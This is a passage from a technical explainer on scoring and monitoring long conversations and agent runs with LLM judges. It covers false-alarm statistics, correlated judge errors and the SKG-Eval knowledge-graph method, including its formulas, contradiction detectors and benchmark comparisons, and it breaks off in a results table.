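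Who&When shows a similar decline within one dataset. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues grouped the hand-crafted logs by length, all three methods did worse on longer logs, with step-by-step judging declining most steeply. All three scored close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. Part of any such decline is unavoidable, since a longer log has more steps that a method could wrongly pick. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also warn that the two benchmarks contain different kinds of task, so length alone may not explain the gap between them.

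Simple arithmetic suggests why step-by-step judging suffers more. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a sound step with probability a and catches the real error, at step F, with probability d. If its errors are independent, its first alarm is correct with probability

(1 − a)^(F − 1) × d

With a false-alarm rate of a = 5% per step, the judge reaches an error at step 5 without a false alarm 81% of the time, but reaches one at step 100 only 0.6% of the time. Binary search also becomes less reliable on longer logs, but more slowly. It needs three decisions to search 8 steps and eight to search 156, so if each decision is right 80% of the time, the search succeeds 51% of the time on 8 steps and 17% on 156. Judging the whole log in one pass takes a single decision at any length, though that decision is harder.

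Organising the evidence better has helped more than rereading it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues built a method that summarises segments of the log, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether each error came from an earlier instruction. Their method found the right step in 24.1% of the LongRCA logs, three times as often as a single pass did. Deng and colleagues give the judge one segment in full with summaries of the others, and use a graph of how later steps depend on earlier ones. Their method reached 49–53% on Who&When.

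Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers that differ from the reference. When two people annotated the same LongRCA log, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) had three experts mark every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. A low score against one reference step can therefore understate how useful a judge is.

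### False alarms from repeated looks

A test with only failed runs does not show how often a judge would interrupt a good one. The earlier calculation, which gave a 63% chance of a false alarm over 100 looks with a 1% false-alarm rate each, assumed that the looks were independent. Consecutive prefixes are almost identical, so the looks are correlated and the chance is lower. In an extreme case, the judge might have a 10% false-alarm rate per look on one conversation in ten, perhaps because the customer is sarcastic, and never raise a false alarm on the others. The average rate per look would still be 1%, but only about 10% of conversations would have a false alarm.

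*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) measured the false-alarm rate over whole runs by calling judges after every turn of sound and failed agent runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised at least one false alarm in 43.2% of the sound runs. Runs in the dataset average 11.5 turns, so if the judgments were independent, the false-alarm rate would be about 5% per turn. At that rate, almost every sound 100-turn run would have at least one false alarm.

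A 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained for the task raised false alarms in only 2.4% of sound runs and located errors more accurately than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its lead in accuracy was much larger in mathematics and coding, where most failures contained inserted errors, than in more open-ended tasks, where most failures were natural, so it may have learned some of the traces that Xu and Gao describe. Still, the result suggests that training a judge on prefixes of sound runs can prevent many false alarms.

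A developer can also set a stricter threshold for each look. Allowing a 0.05% chance of a false alarm per look keeps the chance of any false alarm over 100 looks to at most 5%, because the chance of at least one event can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. This holds however the looks are correlated, but the threshold is often stricter than necessary, and checking a rate of one false alarm in 2,000 sound turns takes a lot of data.

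Calibrating on whole conversations is usually more practical. The developer takes the highest alarm score from each of several hundred conversations known to be sound, then sets the threshold so that only 5% of those scores exceed it. This automatically accounts for the correlation between turns, provided future conversations resemble the old ones and are about as long.

That condition can fail. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors for robots. In most simulated tests, they raised false alarms in 8–9% of successful episodes, close to the target, but this rose to 19–37% when several conditions changed together and failures became frequent. Five calibration runs were also too few to set a 10% threshold, and a chat monitor calibrated on a handful of conversations would have the same problem.

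Thresholds on single scores ignore evidence that builds up slowly. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies a classical alternative called CUSUM to agents. If x_t measures how abnormal turn t looks and c is an allowance for ordinary variation, CUSUM keeps the running total

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − c)

and raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold. One odd turn may not be enough, but several slightly bad ones add up. The developer still has to calibrate the threshold, since even a sound conversation will usually cross it eventually if it goes on long enough.

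Some tests keep their guarantee no matter how many times one looks. At each turn, the developer converts the new evidence into a non-negative number e_t whose expected value, given everything before it, is at most 1 if the conversation is sound. By Ville's inequality, the running product e_1 × e_2 × … × e_t then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The condition "given everything before it" is hard to meet, because a judge that misreads turn 3 will often misread it again when turn 4 arrives. Multiplying the two verdicts as if each were new evidence would break the guarantee.

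### Why averaging several calls may not help

Repeating a judge call and averaging the scores reduces random variation, but it leaves any error the calls share. Let the error of each call have variance s², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two calls. The average of k calls then has an error variance of

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Three calls reduce the variance to 33% of its original value if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 73% if ρ = 0.6. At ρ = 0.6, no number of calls can bring it below 60%, even though the developer pays for every call.

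Judges' errors were often correlated when *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 57 coding runs, 47 of which had failed. Each judge was asked for the first mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in 52 of the 57 runs, and Astra gave the same answer three times in a row on 19 of 20 runs. But when Shen and colleagues measured which step had done the most damage, they found that each of these two judges had named it in only three of the 47 failed runs. The two judges therefore mostly agreed on some other step, and averaging their answers would have made the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

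Judges from different developers should share fewer errors. A study by In and colleagues found that repeated calls to GPT-5.1 disagreed with one another much less than different models did. They then compared three calls to one model with one call to each of three models. They scored how well the combined ranking of faulty steps matched the experts' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. On hand-crafted logs, the best single model scored 0.44 and the mixed groups scored 0.48–0.50. Every mixed group also beat the best single model on the automatically generated logs, though by less.

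Successive prefix scores have the same weakness as repeated calls. The calls after turns 40 and 41 share 40 turns of text, so the second verdict only weakly confirms the first.

### Prefix scores lack hindsight

A prefix score and a one-pass score can disagree without either being wrong. A one-pass judge reads the complete log, and in these benchmarks it usually also has the information that the task failed, while a prefix judge has to decide whether to raise an alarm before the outcome is available. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues treat the two as separate tasks with separate leaderboards.

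The benchmarks mostly score answers with hindsight. LongRCA Bench, for example, counts an error as the root cause only if it is still uncorrected at the end. Suppose an agent misreads a price at step 10, corrects it at step 15, and makes the fatal mistake at step 40. An alarm at step 10 is reasonable given the evidence at that point, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. Exact-step accuracy therefore penalizes step-by-step judging, so the comparison on long logs probably makes it look somewhat worse than it is.

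What a live monitor needs is closer to the chance that the task will still succeed. Shen and colleagues call this the prefix value:

V(h_t) = Pr(success | history up to step t)

One study measured how each step affected a coding agent's chance of success by restarting the agent many times from points in its own failed runs and counting how often it succeeded. If the agent succeeds in six of eight restarts from step 20 but in only one of eight from step 21, most of the drop in its chance of success came from step 21. An average run needed 331 restarts, so this method is suited to testing judges but not to monitoring live traffic.

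The judges had read the finished runs, but their answers rarely matched these measurements. On the failed runs, only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in V. V did not drop at all at 66% of the steps they named. A judge can see from the text of a run where a mistake became visible, but not whether the agent would usually have recovered from it.

Both GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs, while a human annotator flagged at most one. Some of these may have been real mistakes that the agent later fixed, but acting on the reports would still have interrupted successful runs.

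Shen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing where to abandon a failing run and start again. Choosing by the measured values raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while choosing by a judge's answer lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. The failed runs came from only 21 tasks, and the judges had not scored them prefix by prefix. To test whether a live judge is useful, a developer could measure V on a small sample of runs and check whether the judge's prefix scores fall when V does.

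## How can a knowledge graph replace rereading the conversation?

A full-prefix judge rereads old turns mainly to check whether the new reply fits them. A knowledge graph of the facts stated so far can replace some of this rereading.

The idea is older than the current interest in LLM judges. *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs* (2022) used the properties of a graph built during a conversation to measure the conversation's quality. SKG-Eval, which Shil and Samui published in May 2026, scores every turn against such a graph. In their tests, its scores agreed with human ratings more closely than those of a GPT-4o judge that read the whole history.

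SKG-Eval gives each turn three scores between 0 and 1. Local relevance measures whether the reply addresses the question, historical consistency measures whether the reply connects to the earlier conversation, and logical coherence falls when the reply contradicts an earlier fact. The language model only extracts the triples, and a program computes all three scores and combines them into a turn-level score.

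### Building the graph

The extractor is Nemotron 3 Nano, a small language model from Nvidia. It is instructed to extract every fact that the text states explicitly, infer nothing, and preserve negations and numbers. Besides subject, relation and object, each triple has type labels for the subject and object (such as person, time or number), an importance score between 0 and 1, and a label that marks the relation as "exclusive" (it can have only one value) or "additive" (it can have several).

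The program then compares the embedding of each subject with those of the nodes already in the graph. If the cosine similarity with an old node is at least 0.80, the program reuses that node. Without this step, "headphones" in turn 2 and "the headset" in turn 5 would be separate nodes, and the program would never compare their return periods. Next, it adds a fact edge from subject to object. Finally, it adds a semantic edge between each new node and every older node with a similarity above 0.50. A semantic edge shows only that two labels have related meanings.

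The merging threshold can cause both false merges and missed ones. "Wired headphones" and "wireless headphones" could easily have a similarity above 0.80, and after a merge their different return periods would look like a contradiction. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), which covers matching database records, warns that a single false match can collapse whole clusters. It proposes verifying each merge and adjusting the confidence threshold for records with few filled-in fields. A node label of one or two words contains even less information than most such records.

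Checking merges with a language model does not prevent every error. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method that Shil and Samui cite, used a model to confirm each proposed group of synonyms, but its graphs still contained some wrongly merged nodes and some duplicates that should have been merged.

The extractor may also name subjects inconsistently. Its prompt asks it to use the same subject names across turns, but the template contains only the current text, so the model has no access to earlier names. Suppose the shop's assistant replies in turn 5, "The return period is 14 days." From that reply alone, the extractor may produce (return period, is, 14 days), with no mention of headphones. The fact from turn 2 is attached to the headphones node, so the program would have nothing to compare.

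Giving the extractor some history reduces this problem. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had a model split each reply into separate claims, using the preceding dialogue as context. When they removed the dialogue from that step, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 81.7% to 77.2%. Sending the whole dialogue would bring back the quadratic cost, but the last two or three turns would often be enough to resolve a pronoun or a missing subject.

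### Relevance and consistency

For local relevance, the program embeds the user's question and each sentence of the reply. Let m_q be the highest similarity between the question and any one sentence. If the developer has a reference answer, m_r is the highest similarity between that answer and any one sentence. The score is

S_loc = 0.4 m_q + 0.6 m_r

when there is a reference answer and the question has at least 10 words. Otherwise, S_loc = m_q.

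Taking the maximum avoids penalising a reply that answers in one sentence and then elaborates, but it also gives full credit to a reply with one relevant sentence and ten irrelevant ones. A live chat normally has no reference answer, so the score depends entirely on similarity to the question, and a sentence that just repeats the question would score very high.

A short reply such as "Yes" has little meaning on its own, so the program embeds the question and reply together and uses that embedding in place of the reply's own. It then compares the question with a text that contains the question, so even a wrong or evasive short reply will probably look relevant.

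Historical consistency depends on the new nodes. Each new node u gets an anchor value a(u):

- 1.0 if a fact edge connects it to an older node
- 0.65 if only a semantic edge does
- 0.20 if neither does

The program averages these values, weighted by each node's importance ι(u):

S_graph = Σ ι(u) a(u) / Σ ι(u)

In one of Shil and Samui's examples, a turn adds the nodes "metabolic rate" (importance 0.85) and "weight gain" (0.60) to a conversation about metabolism. "Metabolic rate" has a semantic edge to the old node "metabolism", and "weight gain" has no edge to any old node. The turn's score is (0.85 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.20) / 1.45, or about 0.46.

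But the similarity between "metabolic rate" and "metabolism" in this example is 0.88, above the merging threshold of 0.80. If the program applied that threshold, it would merge the two, "weight gain" would have a fact edge to an old node, and the score would be 1.0. A single merging decision can therefore more than double this part of the score.

Graph connections are a poor guide when a user asks a series of separate questions on one theme. SKG-Eval therefore also compares the reply with the first turn and takes the better result:

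S_cons = max(S_graph, 0.85 × cos(reply, first turn))

This comparison uses one embedding for the whole reply. The embedding model that Shil and Samui use cuts off text after 384 word pieces (roughly 300 English words) by default, according to its Hugging Face documentation, *all mpnet base v2*. Anything later in a long reply therefore has no effect on the comparison.

### Finding contradictions

For logical coherence, the program goes through the nodes that the new turn mentions and pairs each new fact at a node with each older fact at the same node. It skips nodes such as "I", "you" and "thing", which would connect unrelated facts. For each pair, it computes the similarity of the two relations (rs) and of the two objects (os), and then applies these checks in order:

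| Check | Condition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Exactly one relation contains a word such as "not", "no" or "never"; os > 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Antonyms | The relations are opposites in a fixed list, such as increase/decrease; os > 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Different intent | For example, one is a statement and the other is advice | Skip the pair |
| Elaboration | The new fact elaborates, diagnoses or offers a solution | Skip the pair |
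| Unrelated facts | rs < 0.15 or os < 0.10 | Skip the pair |
| Numbers | rs > 0.70; the numbers differ | 0.92 |
| Exclusive value | Both relations are exclusive; rs > 0.85; os < 0.35 | 1 − os |
| Exclusive value, same type | Both relations are exclusive; the objects have the same type; rs > 0.85; os < 0.85 | 1 − os, but at least 0.60 |
| Drift | rs > 0.60; os between 0.10 and 0.75 | 1 − os if os < 0.40, otherwise 0.45 |

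The program stops at the first check that applies. (The negation check also ignores elaborations, diagnoses and solutions.) The coherence score is 1 minus the highest confidence found in any pair, or 1 if no detector fires:

S_log = 1 − max c

If the facts in the shop chat are extracted correctly, the two about returns have the same relation but different numbers, so the confidence is 0.92 and coherence falls to 0.08. The program can also output the two facts, their turn numbers and the name of the detector, which a developer can check much faster than a judge's general remark about inconsistency.

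Negations and numbers need their own rules because embeddings handle them badly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about obesity research with a paraphrase and with its negation. One embedding model gave the negation a higher similarity score (0.94) than the paraphrase (0.82). Three other models also scored the negation higher, by smaller margins.

Word-based rules make different mistakes. The negation detector would flag "slows metabolism" and "does not speed up metabolism" as a conflict, even though they are compatible, because the objects are identical and only one relation contains a negation. The number detector compares numerals without converting units, so it would treat "14 days" and "2 weeks" as a conflict.

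The drift detector has a more serious problem, because it does not check whether a relation is exclusive. Suppose the shop's assistant says in turn 3 that the headphones come in black and later adds that they also come in red. The extractor correctly marks the relation as additive, so both exclusive-value checks ignore the pair. But the relations are identical, so the drift detector still fires if the similarity of "black" and "red" is between 0.10 and 0.75. In one of Shil and Samui's test cases, a person says "I wash dirty dishes" and later "I sweep the kitchen floor". Shil and Samui expect the drift detector to report a strong divergence, although the same person can do both.

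The published extraction prompt also has no field for intent, which the third check needs to distinguish recommendations from statements of fact. A developer reproducing the method would have to add one.

### When the user changes the facts

A user can legitimately replace an earlier fact. In Shil and Samui's example, the slogan of a coffee brand is "Morning Spark: Fueling your day", and in turn 2 the user asks the assistant to change it to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind". The program looks for words such as "change", "replace", "update", "switch" and "instead" in the user's message. If it finds a request to revise something, it leaves the old fact out of the comparison.

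This filter depends on the user's choice of words. "Actually, make it salmon" contains none of the listed words, while "Why did the price change?" contains one but is not a request for a revision. The filter also ignores corrections by the assistant. If the shop's real return period is 14 days and the assistant apologises in turn 5 for having said 30, the program still reports a contradiction.

Shil and Samui also leave unclear how long the old fact stays filtered out. They call the filtering temporary in the main text, but in an appendix they mark the old facts as deprecated. If the filter applied only in the turn with the request, the assistant could lose points in turn 3 for repeating the new slogan, because the program would again compare it with the old one. A developer should store the revision permanently to avoid this.

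### Combining the three scores

The turn-level score starts as a weighted average. The weights depend on the length of the question and the reply:

| Type of turn | Relevance | Consistency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Short question with a longer reply | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Any other turn | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Several rules can then lower the result. The most important is the logic gate, which caps the score at 0.40 if coherence is below 0.60. The turn then fails, because it needs a score of 0.60 to pass. If relevance is below 0.50 and consistency is below 0.45, the program multiplies the score by 0.75. If relevance is below 0.20 as well, it also halves the score. These last two penalties do not apply when both the question and the reply are short.

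The gate is necessary because the weights alone would let an incoherent reply pass. In an ordinary turn, a reply with a relevance of 0.80, perfect consistency and zero coherence would score 0.60, which is enough to pass.

But the gate also removes most of the distinction between strong and weak evidence of a contradiction. The lowest confidence any detector can assign is 0.45, which leaves a coherence of 0.55. That is below 0.60, so any detector that fires fails the turn. In most relevant replies, a weak sign of drift and a direct negation both produce a score of exactly 0.40.

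### The breakfast dialogue

Shil and Samui's main worked example is a four-turn conversation about skipping breakfast. The table gives their component scores, the weighted average for an ordinary turn, and the result of applying the gate as they define it.

| Turn and extracted triple | Relevance | Consistency | Coherence | Before gate | After gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
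| 2. (skipping breakfast, triggers, conservation mode) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| 3. (carbohydrates, preferred, fuel source) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.705 | 0.400 |
| 4. (skipping breakfast, has no effect, metabolic rate) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.615 | 0.400 |

Turn 1 has no earlier turns to contradict or connect to, so its consistency and coherence scores are both 1. Turn 2 adds a compatible fact about the same subject and triggers no detector.

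In turn 4, the program finds the node "skipping breakfast" and compares the new fact with the one from turn 1. "Has no effect" contains a negation and "slows" does not, while "metabolic rate" and "metabolism" are very similar. The negation detector therefore fires with a confidence of 0.95, and coherence is 0.05. The weighted average is

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615

This would be a pass, but the gate lowers it to 0.40.

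Turn 3's score does not follow the stated rules. Shil and Samui give the turn a coherence of 0.55 and say that it passes, but the gate should lower its score to 0.40. It is also unclear why its coherence is below 1, since "carbohydrates" and "fuel source" are both new nodes and the program has no older facts about them to compare. If no detector fired, the turn would score 0.84.

A gate at 0.50 would fit the example better, because weak drift leaves a coherence of 0.55 and every other finding leaves 0.40 or less. Weak drift would then lower the score without failing the turn. This gate would not fully solve the problem with additive facts, because the drift detector's confidence rises above 0.60 when the two objects are very different.

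### What happens after a contradiction

SKG-Eval has a quarantine rule to keep bad turns from affecting later scores. If a turn scores below 0.40, the program excludes its nodes and edges from future comparisons. But the gate caps a contradictory turn's score at 0.40, so the contradictory fact stays in the graph unless the turn's weighted average was already below 0.40.

In the breakfast dialogue, the graph would then contain both claims about metabolism, so the assistant would fail any later turn in which it repeated either one. If it repeated in turn 5 that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, the program would find a conflict with turn 4, or with turn 1 if it repeated that there is no effect.

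Raising the quarantine threshold slightly would remove the claim from turn 4, but the program would then always favour the earlier claim, even if it was false, as it probably was in this example. Betts, Richardson and colleagues (2014), in *The causal role of breakfast in energy balance and health*, randomly assigned 33 lean adults to eat breakfast or to fast until noon every day for six weeks. Average resting metabolic rate stayed within 11 kcal a day of its starting level in both groups, but with so few people, a difference of about 100 kcal a day between the groups remains possible. *Six Weeks of Morning Fasting Causes Little Adaptation* found similarly small changes, of no more than 10 kcal a day, in adults with obesity.

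The reply in turn 4 is therefore closer to the evidence on resting metabolism than the reply in turn 1, but it gets a much lower score. Shil and Samui acknowledge that their method mainly checks consistency within the conversation and does not compare claims with outside sources. A shop could most easily fix this by loading its actual policies into the graph before the chat begins and giving them priority over anything the assistant says.

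### The session-level score

To score a whole conversation, SKG-Eval gives recent turns more weight. In a conversation of T turns, turn i has the weight

w_i = e^(0.1(i − 1)) / Σ_j e^(0.1(j − 1))

The program computes the weighted average of the turn-level scores and fits a straight line through them using the same weights. If β is the slope of that line, the session-level score is

S = Σ w_i Q_i + (T/4) β

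with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest end. The slope rewards conversations that improve and penalises those that get worse. Multiplying it by T/4 adds or subtracts about a quarter of the total change along the line.

For the breakfast dialogue, the weights are about 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%. If turn 3 keeps its score of 0.705, the weighted average is 0.71, the slope is −0.19, and the session-level score is 0.53. If the gate lowers turn 3 to 0.40, the session-level score is 0.42.

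In a long conversation, the formula can lower or raise the score for a contradiction, depending on where it occurs. Suppose every turn in a 100-turn conversation scores 0.90 except for one contradiction, which scores 0.40. A contradiction in turn 100 lowers the session-level score from 0.90 to 0.74, but one in turn 76 raises it to 0.91. In the second case, the low score slightly reduces the weighted average, but it also makes the later turns look like an improvement, and the multiplied slope has the larger effect.

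At this length, a single failure in any of the first 86 turns raises the session-level score. The increase is small, but a developer who looked only at that score would miss almost all of these failures. The turn-level scores and the list of contradictions are much more useful for finding them.

### How the work grows with length

SKG-Eval makes one extractor call per turn, so the number of language-model calls grows linearly with the number of turns. Total input also grows linearly if each call contains only the new turn. The output can still be long because every triple has nine fields. Five triples would probably take several hundred tokens, more than a judge needs for a short verdict.

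The graph operations outside the model do grow quadratically. When each turn adds m new nodes, the program compares them with all m(t − 1) nodes from earlier turns. Over T turns, that makes

m² T(T − 1)/2

comparisons. With five new nodes per turn, a 100-turn conversation needs 123,750 cosine comparisons, and a 1,000-turn conversation needs about 12.5 million.

These comparisons take very little compute. Each embedding has 768 entries, so 123,750 comparisons take about 95 million multiplications. The extractor needs roughly 3 billion multiplications per token, about one for each parameter it uses. Linking all the nodes of the 100-turn conversation therefore takes less arithmetic than processing one token with the extractor. At 1,000 turns, linking takes about as much arithmetic as processing three tokens.

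The number of possible contradictions also grows. Shil and Samui describe the contradiction engine as nearly linear because each node usually has few facts. That is reasonable when a conversation covers many subjects, but a long support chat may keep returning to one product. If every turn adds two facts about the headphones, the program must compare the two new facts in turn 100 with 198 old ones, for a total of 396 pairs.

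This still takes little compute, but any pair can trigger a false alarm, and a single false alarm fails the turn. If the detectors wrongly fired on 0.1% of pairs and their errors were independent, turn 100 would have a 33% chance of a false alarm. A developer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on long conversations as well as short test cases.

### What the graph leaves out

A triple records what someone said about a subject but very little about how they said it. A polite reply and a rude one can produce the same triples, so the graph is unsuitable for scoring tone and can't show that an assistant has gradually become less patient.

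Triples can also lose conditions and background. *Data Overdose?* (2025) gives the example (subtle biomarkers, have been identified by, researchers), which omits that researchers had previously overlooked the biomarkers. In the shop example, "30 days if unopened" and "14 days if opened" could become two conflicting return periods. *Data Overdose?* adds a fourth field for context, which would preserve the condition, but the contradiction program would also need a rule for using that field.

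Implied facts are harder to represent. The assistant could tell the customer, "I'm afraid three weeks would be too late." This conflicts with the 30-day return period, but it doesn't mention a return period, and the extractor's instructions forbid inference. A judge reading the transcript would have a good chance of noticing the conflict. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) asks the model to infer implied facts, but notes that some information still does not fit into a triple. Allowing inference could also add claims to the graph that the assistant never made.

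A knowledge graph can also omit the information needed to catch a mistake. If a customer asks for vegetarian recipes and the assistant later suggests chicken soup, the two turns may have no node in common. Detecting the mistake requires knowing that chicken is not vegetarian and that the request still applies. If the extractor reads only the assistant's replies, the request never enters the graph.

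A knowledge graph can miss even explicit facts. *SocraticKG* (Choi, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction on 100 articles, each with 15 facts the graph should contain. When models extracted triples directly from the text, the share of facts preserved ranged from 66.5% with a small Qwen model to 86.8% with Claude Sonnet 4. When the models first wrote questions and answers about the text, the range rose to 73.4–96.3%. Newer models may do better, and a chat turn is usually shorter than an article.

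The program can detect a contradiction only if the graph contains both conflicting facts. If the extractor preserves each fact independently with probability p, it preserves both with probability p², which is 44% at p = 0.665, 75% at p = 0.868 and 93% at p = 0.963. These are upper limits on the detection rate, because the program must also match the subjects and recognise the conflict.

SKG-Eval also gives high scores when extraction fails. If the extractor returns no triples, the turn has no new nodes and no possible contradictions, so consistency and coherence are both 1. An ordinary reply with a relevance of only 0.50 would then score 0.75. A developer should record how many triples each turn produces and treat a long reply with no triples as unscored.

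Results from a similar method suggest that the lost context can matter a great deal. Lewis and colleagues store claims as sentences and have a language model check new claims against them. They tested this on 250 dialogues with a contradiction and 250 without. GPT-5 found 15.2% of the contradictions from the stored claims alone, and 86.4% when it also had the full dialogue. In one example, the claims were that the assistant's brother lives out of town and that he lives in the city. On their own, these could refer to two brothers, but the conversation made clear that there was only one.

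This comparison probably exaggerates the problem for a graph like SKG-Eval's. Lewis and colleagues' method stores only claims that it has verified or classified as subjective. These dialogues came without reference documents, so it may never have stored many of the earlier factual claims. Stored claims also helped weaker judges, even when the full dialogue was available. Removing them lowered DeepSeek-V3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 72.7 to 50.0, but lowered GPT-5's only from 86.1 to 85.1.

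A scorer can keep the original text without rereading all of it. *GAAMA* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, stores every turn word for word and links each extracted fact to the turn it came from. If SKG-Eval did the same, it could retrieve the two relevant turns whenever a detector fired and ask a judge whether they conflict. With 500-token turns and 1,000 tokens of instructions, each check would need about 2,000 input tokens, however long the conversation was. The judge could then dismiss the alarm about the headphones' colours, but it would never receive a contradiction that the detectors missed.

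## How accurate and how cheap is graph-based scoring?

In its developers' tests, SKG-Eval outperformed the GPT-4o judge and cost about 1/38 as much. However, most of the test conversations were probably short, and the price difference between GPT-4o and the language model SKG-Eval uses is large enough to explain the entire saving.

### The benchmarks and the ratings

Shil and Samui used two benchmarks, MT-Bench and the much harder MultiChallenge. MT-Bench is the set of two-turn conversations from Zheng and colleagues. For *MultiChallenge*, Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) collected 273 conversations that each end with a user message for the tested model to answer. They included only conversations in which at least three of six leading models failed.

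In 113 of the conversations, the reply must take into account something the user mentioned earlier. For example, a user who has said that his girlfriend has a nut allergy later asks for dessert recipes. A mistake here would be as hard to catch with a graph of stated facts as the one with the vegetarian who is offered chicken soup. Another 69 conversations test whether the model still follows an instruction from the first turn, and 41 ask it to edit an earlier version of a text. The remaining 50 test whether the model stays consistent with its own replies, which is closest to what SKG-Eval's contradiction detectors look for.

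Shil and Samui had models answer the user messages in order, with their own earlier replies in the context. Where no human ratings existed, three annotators rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5. Their average agreement was κ = 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper does not give the sample size.

The annotators rated local relevance, historical consistency, logical coherence, severity of contradictions, and usefulness. The first three are also SKG-Eval's three component scores, so the ratings may favour it. The GPT-4o judge was also instructed to mark down factual errors, which were not among the annotators' criteria, so it could disagree with them about replies that were consistent but false.

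### Agreement with human ratings

SKG-Eval used the small Nemotron model as its extractor and kept the same thresholds on both benchmarks. Shil and Samui compared it with five other scorers. ECoh is a small model trained to rate the coherence of single replies, LLM-Eval asks for four ratings in one prompt, and DeepEval is a framework for running LLM judges. The other two were plain GPT-4o judges, one with the conversation history and one without. The table gives the rank correlation between each scorer's session-level scores and the human ratings.

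| Scorer | MT-Bench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| ECoh | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| LLM-Eval | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, latest turn only | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| DeepEval with GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o with history | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| SKG-Eval | 0.73 | 0.74 |

SKG-Eval led the judge with history by 0.13 on MultiChallenge and 0.07 on MT-Bench. Shil and Samui report that both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01). An MT-Bench conversation has only one earlier turn to remember, so something other than better memory over long conversations must explain the lead there. It may also have contributed to the lead on MultiChallenge.

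SKG-Eval also leads at the turn level, but by smaller margins of 0.08 on MultiChallenge and 0.05 on MT-Bench. It is unclear what its turn-level scores were compared with, because the annotators were told to rate whole conversations, not individual turns.

Shil and Samui also removed or replaced parts of SKG-Eval one at a time and measured the session-level correlation on MultiChallenge again:

| Change | Correlation |
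|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Replace the contradiction detectors with a language-inference model | 0.65 |
| Stop merging nodes across turns | 0.67 |
| Remove the labels for kinds of fact, such as definition or quantity | 0.69 |
| Compare the reply only with the question | 0.70 |
| Weight all turns equally | 0.70 |
| Stop comparing replies with the first turn | 0.71 |
| Stop quarantining bad turns | 0.71 |
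| Use a fixed multiplier for the trend | 0.72 |

The language-inference model classifies whether one sentence contradicts another. The detectors and the merging of nodes matter most, but every reduced version still beats the GPT-4o judge's 0.61, so no single part is responsible for the lead.

One of these changes suggests that the comparison was uneven. When SKG-Eval was restricted to comparing the reply with the question, its result dropped to 0.70. SKG-Eval already works that way when it has no reference answers, so the restriction should then have made little or no difference. The drop therefore implies that it had reference answers for at least some turns, while the published prompts for the GPT-4o judges contain none. SKG-Eval would still lead by 0.09 without them. It is also unclear where the references came from, since Sirdeshmukh and colleagues write that most MultiChallenge conversations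 have no single correct answer.

### GPT-4o was a weak judge to beat

GPT-4o is a poor choice of judge for MultiChallenge because it is bad at the task. In the human evaluation by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, its replies passed 12.5% of the time, the lowest score of the six models. By April 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard had reached 75.5%, although the grading and some of the tasks had changed.

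Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had already found that when judges received the raw history and general criteria for passing, their verdicts matched those of human raters only 36–37% of the time. Tossing a coin would have matched more often, and failing every reply would have matched about 77% of the time, because the human raters passed so few. The judges must have passed many replies that the human raters failed.

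Agreement rose to about 94% when a person wrote a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contain nuts. The judge then needed only the question and the final reply, because the person had, in effect, read the history and put the one relevant fact into the question. This works well for a fixed test set but not for live chats.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that, even with these questions, GPT-4o "frequently mis-scores" MultiChallenge replies, and that a reasoning model, o3-mini, graded inspected samples much more accurately. Grading with o3-mini instead of GPT-4o raised GPT-4.1's score from 38.3% to 46.2%. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that a later switch to Gemini 2.5 Pro improved agreement with human raters by more than five percentage points. Gupta and Siegel also revised 54 tasks to remove ambiguities.

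The GPT-4o judges in the SKG-Eval comparison were also at a disadvantage because their prompts demanded a single integer from 1 to 5 with no explanation, so they could not write out their reasoning before answering. A current reasoning model with the full history would probably do better than 0.61, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would reach 0.74.

### A probe built around the detectors

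Shil and Samui also built SKG-Probe, a test of how well scorers detect contradictions. It has six short scenarios, each targeting a particular part of SKG-Eval. In the scenario for the number detector, for example, a speaker claims to own three dogs and later claims to own one. The table gives F1 scores in percent, including SKG-Eval's score when the detector for each scenario's type of contradiction is switched off.

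| Type | GPT-4o with history | SKG-Eval | SKG-Eval without that detector |
|---|---|---|---|
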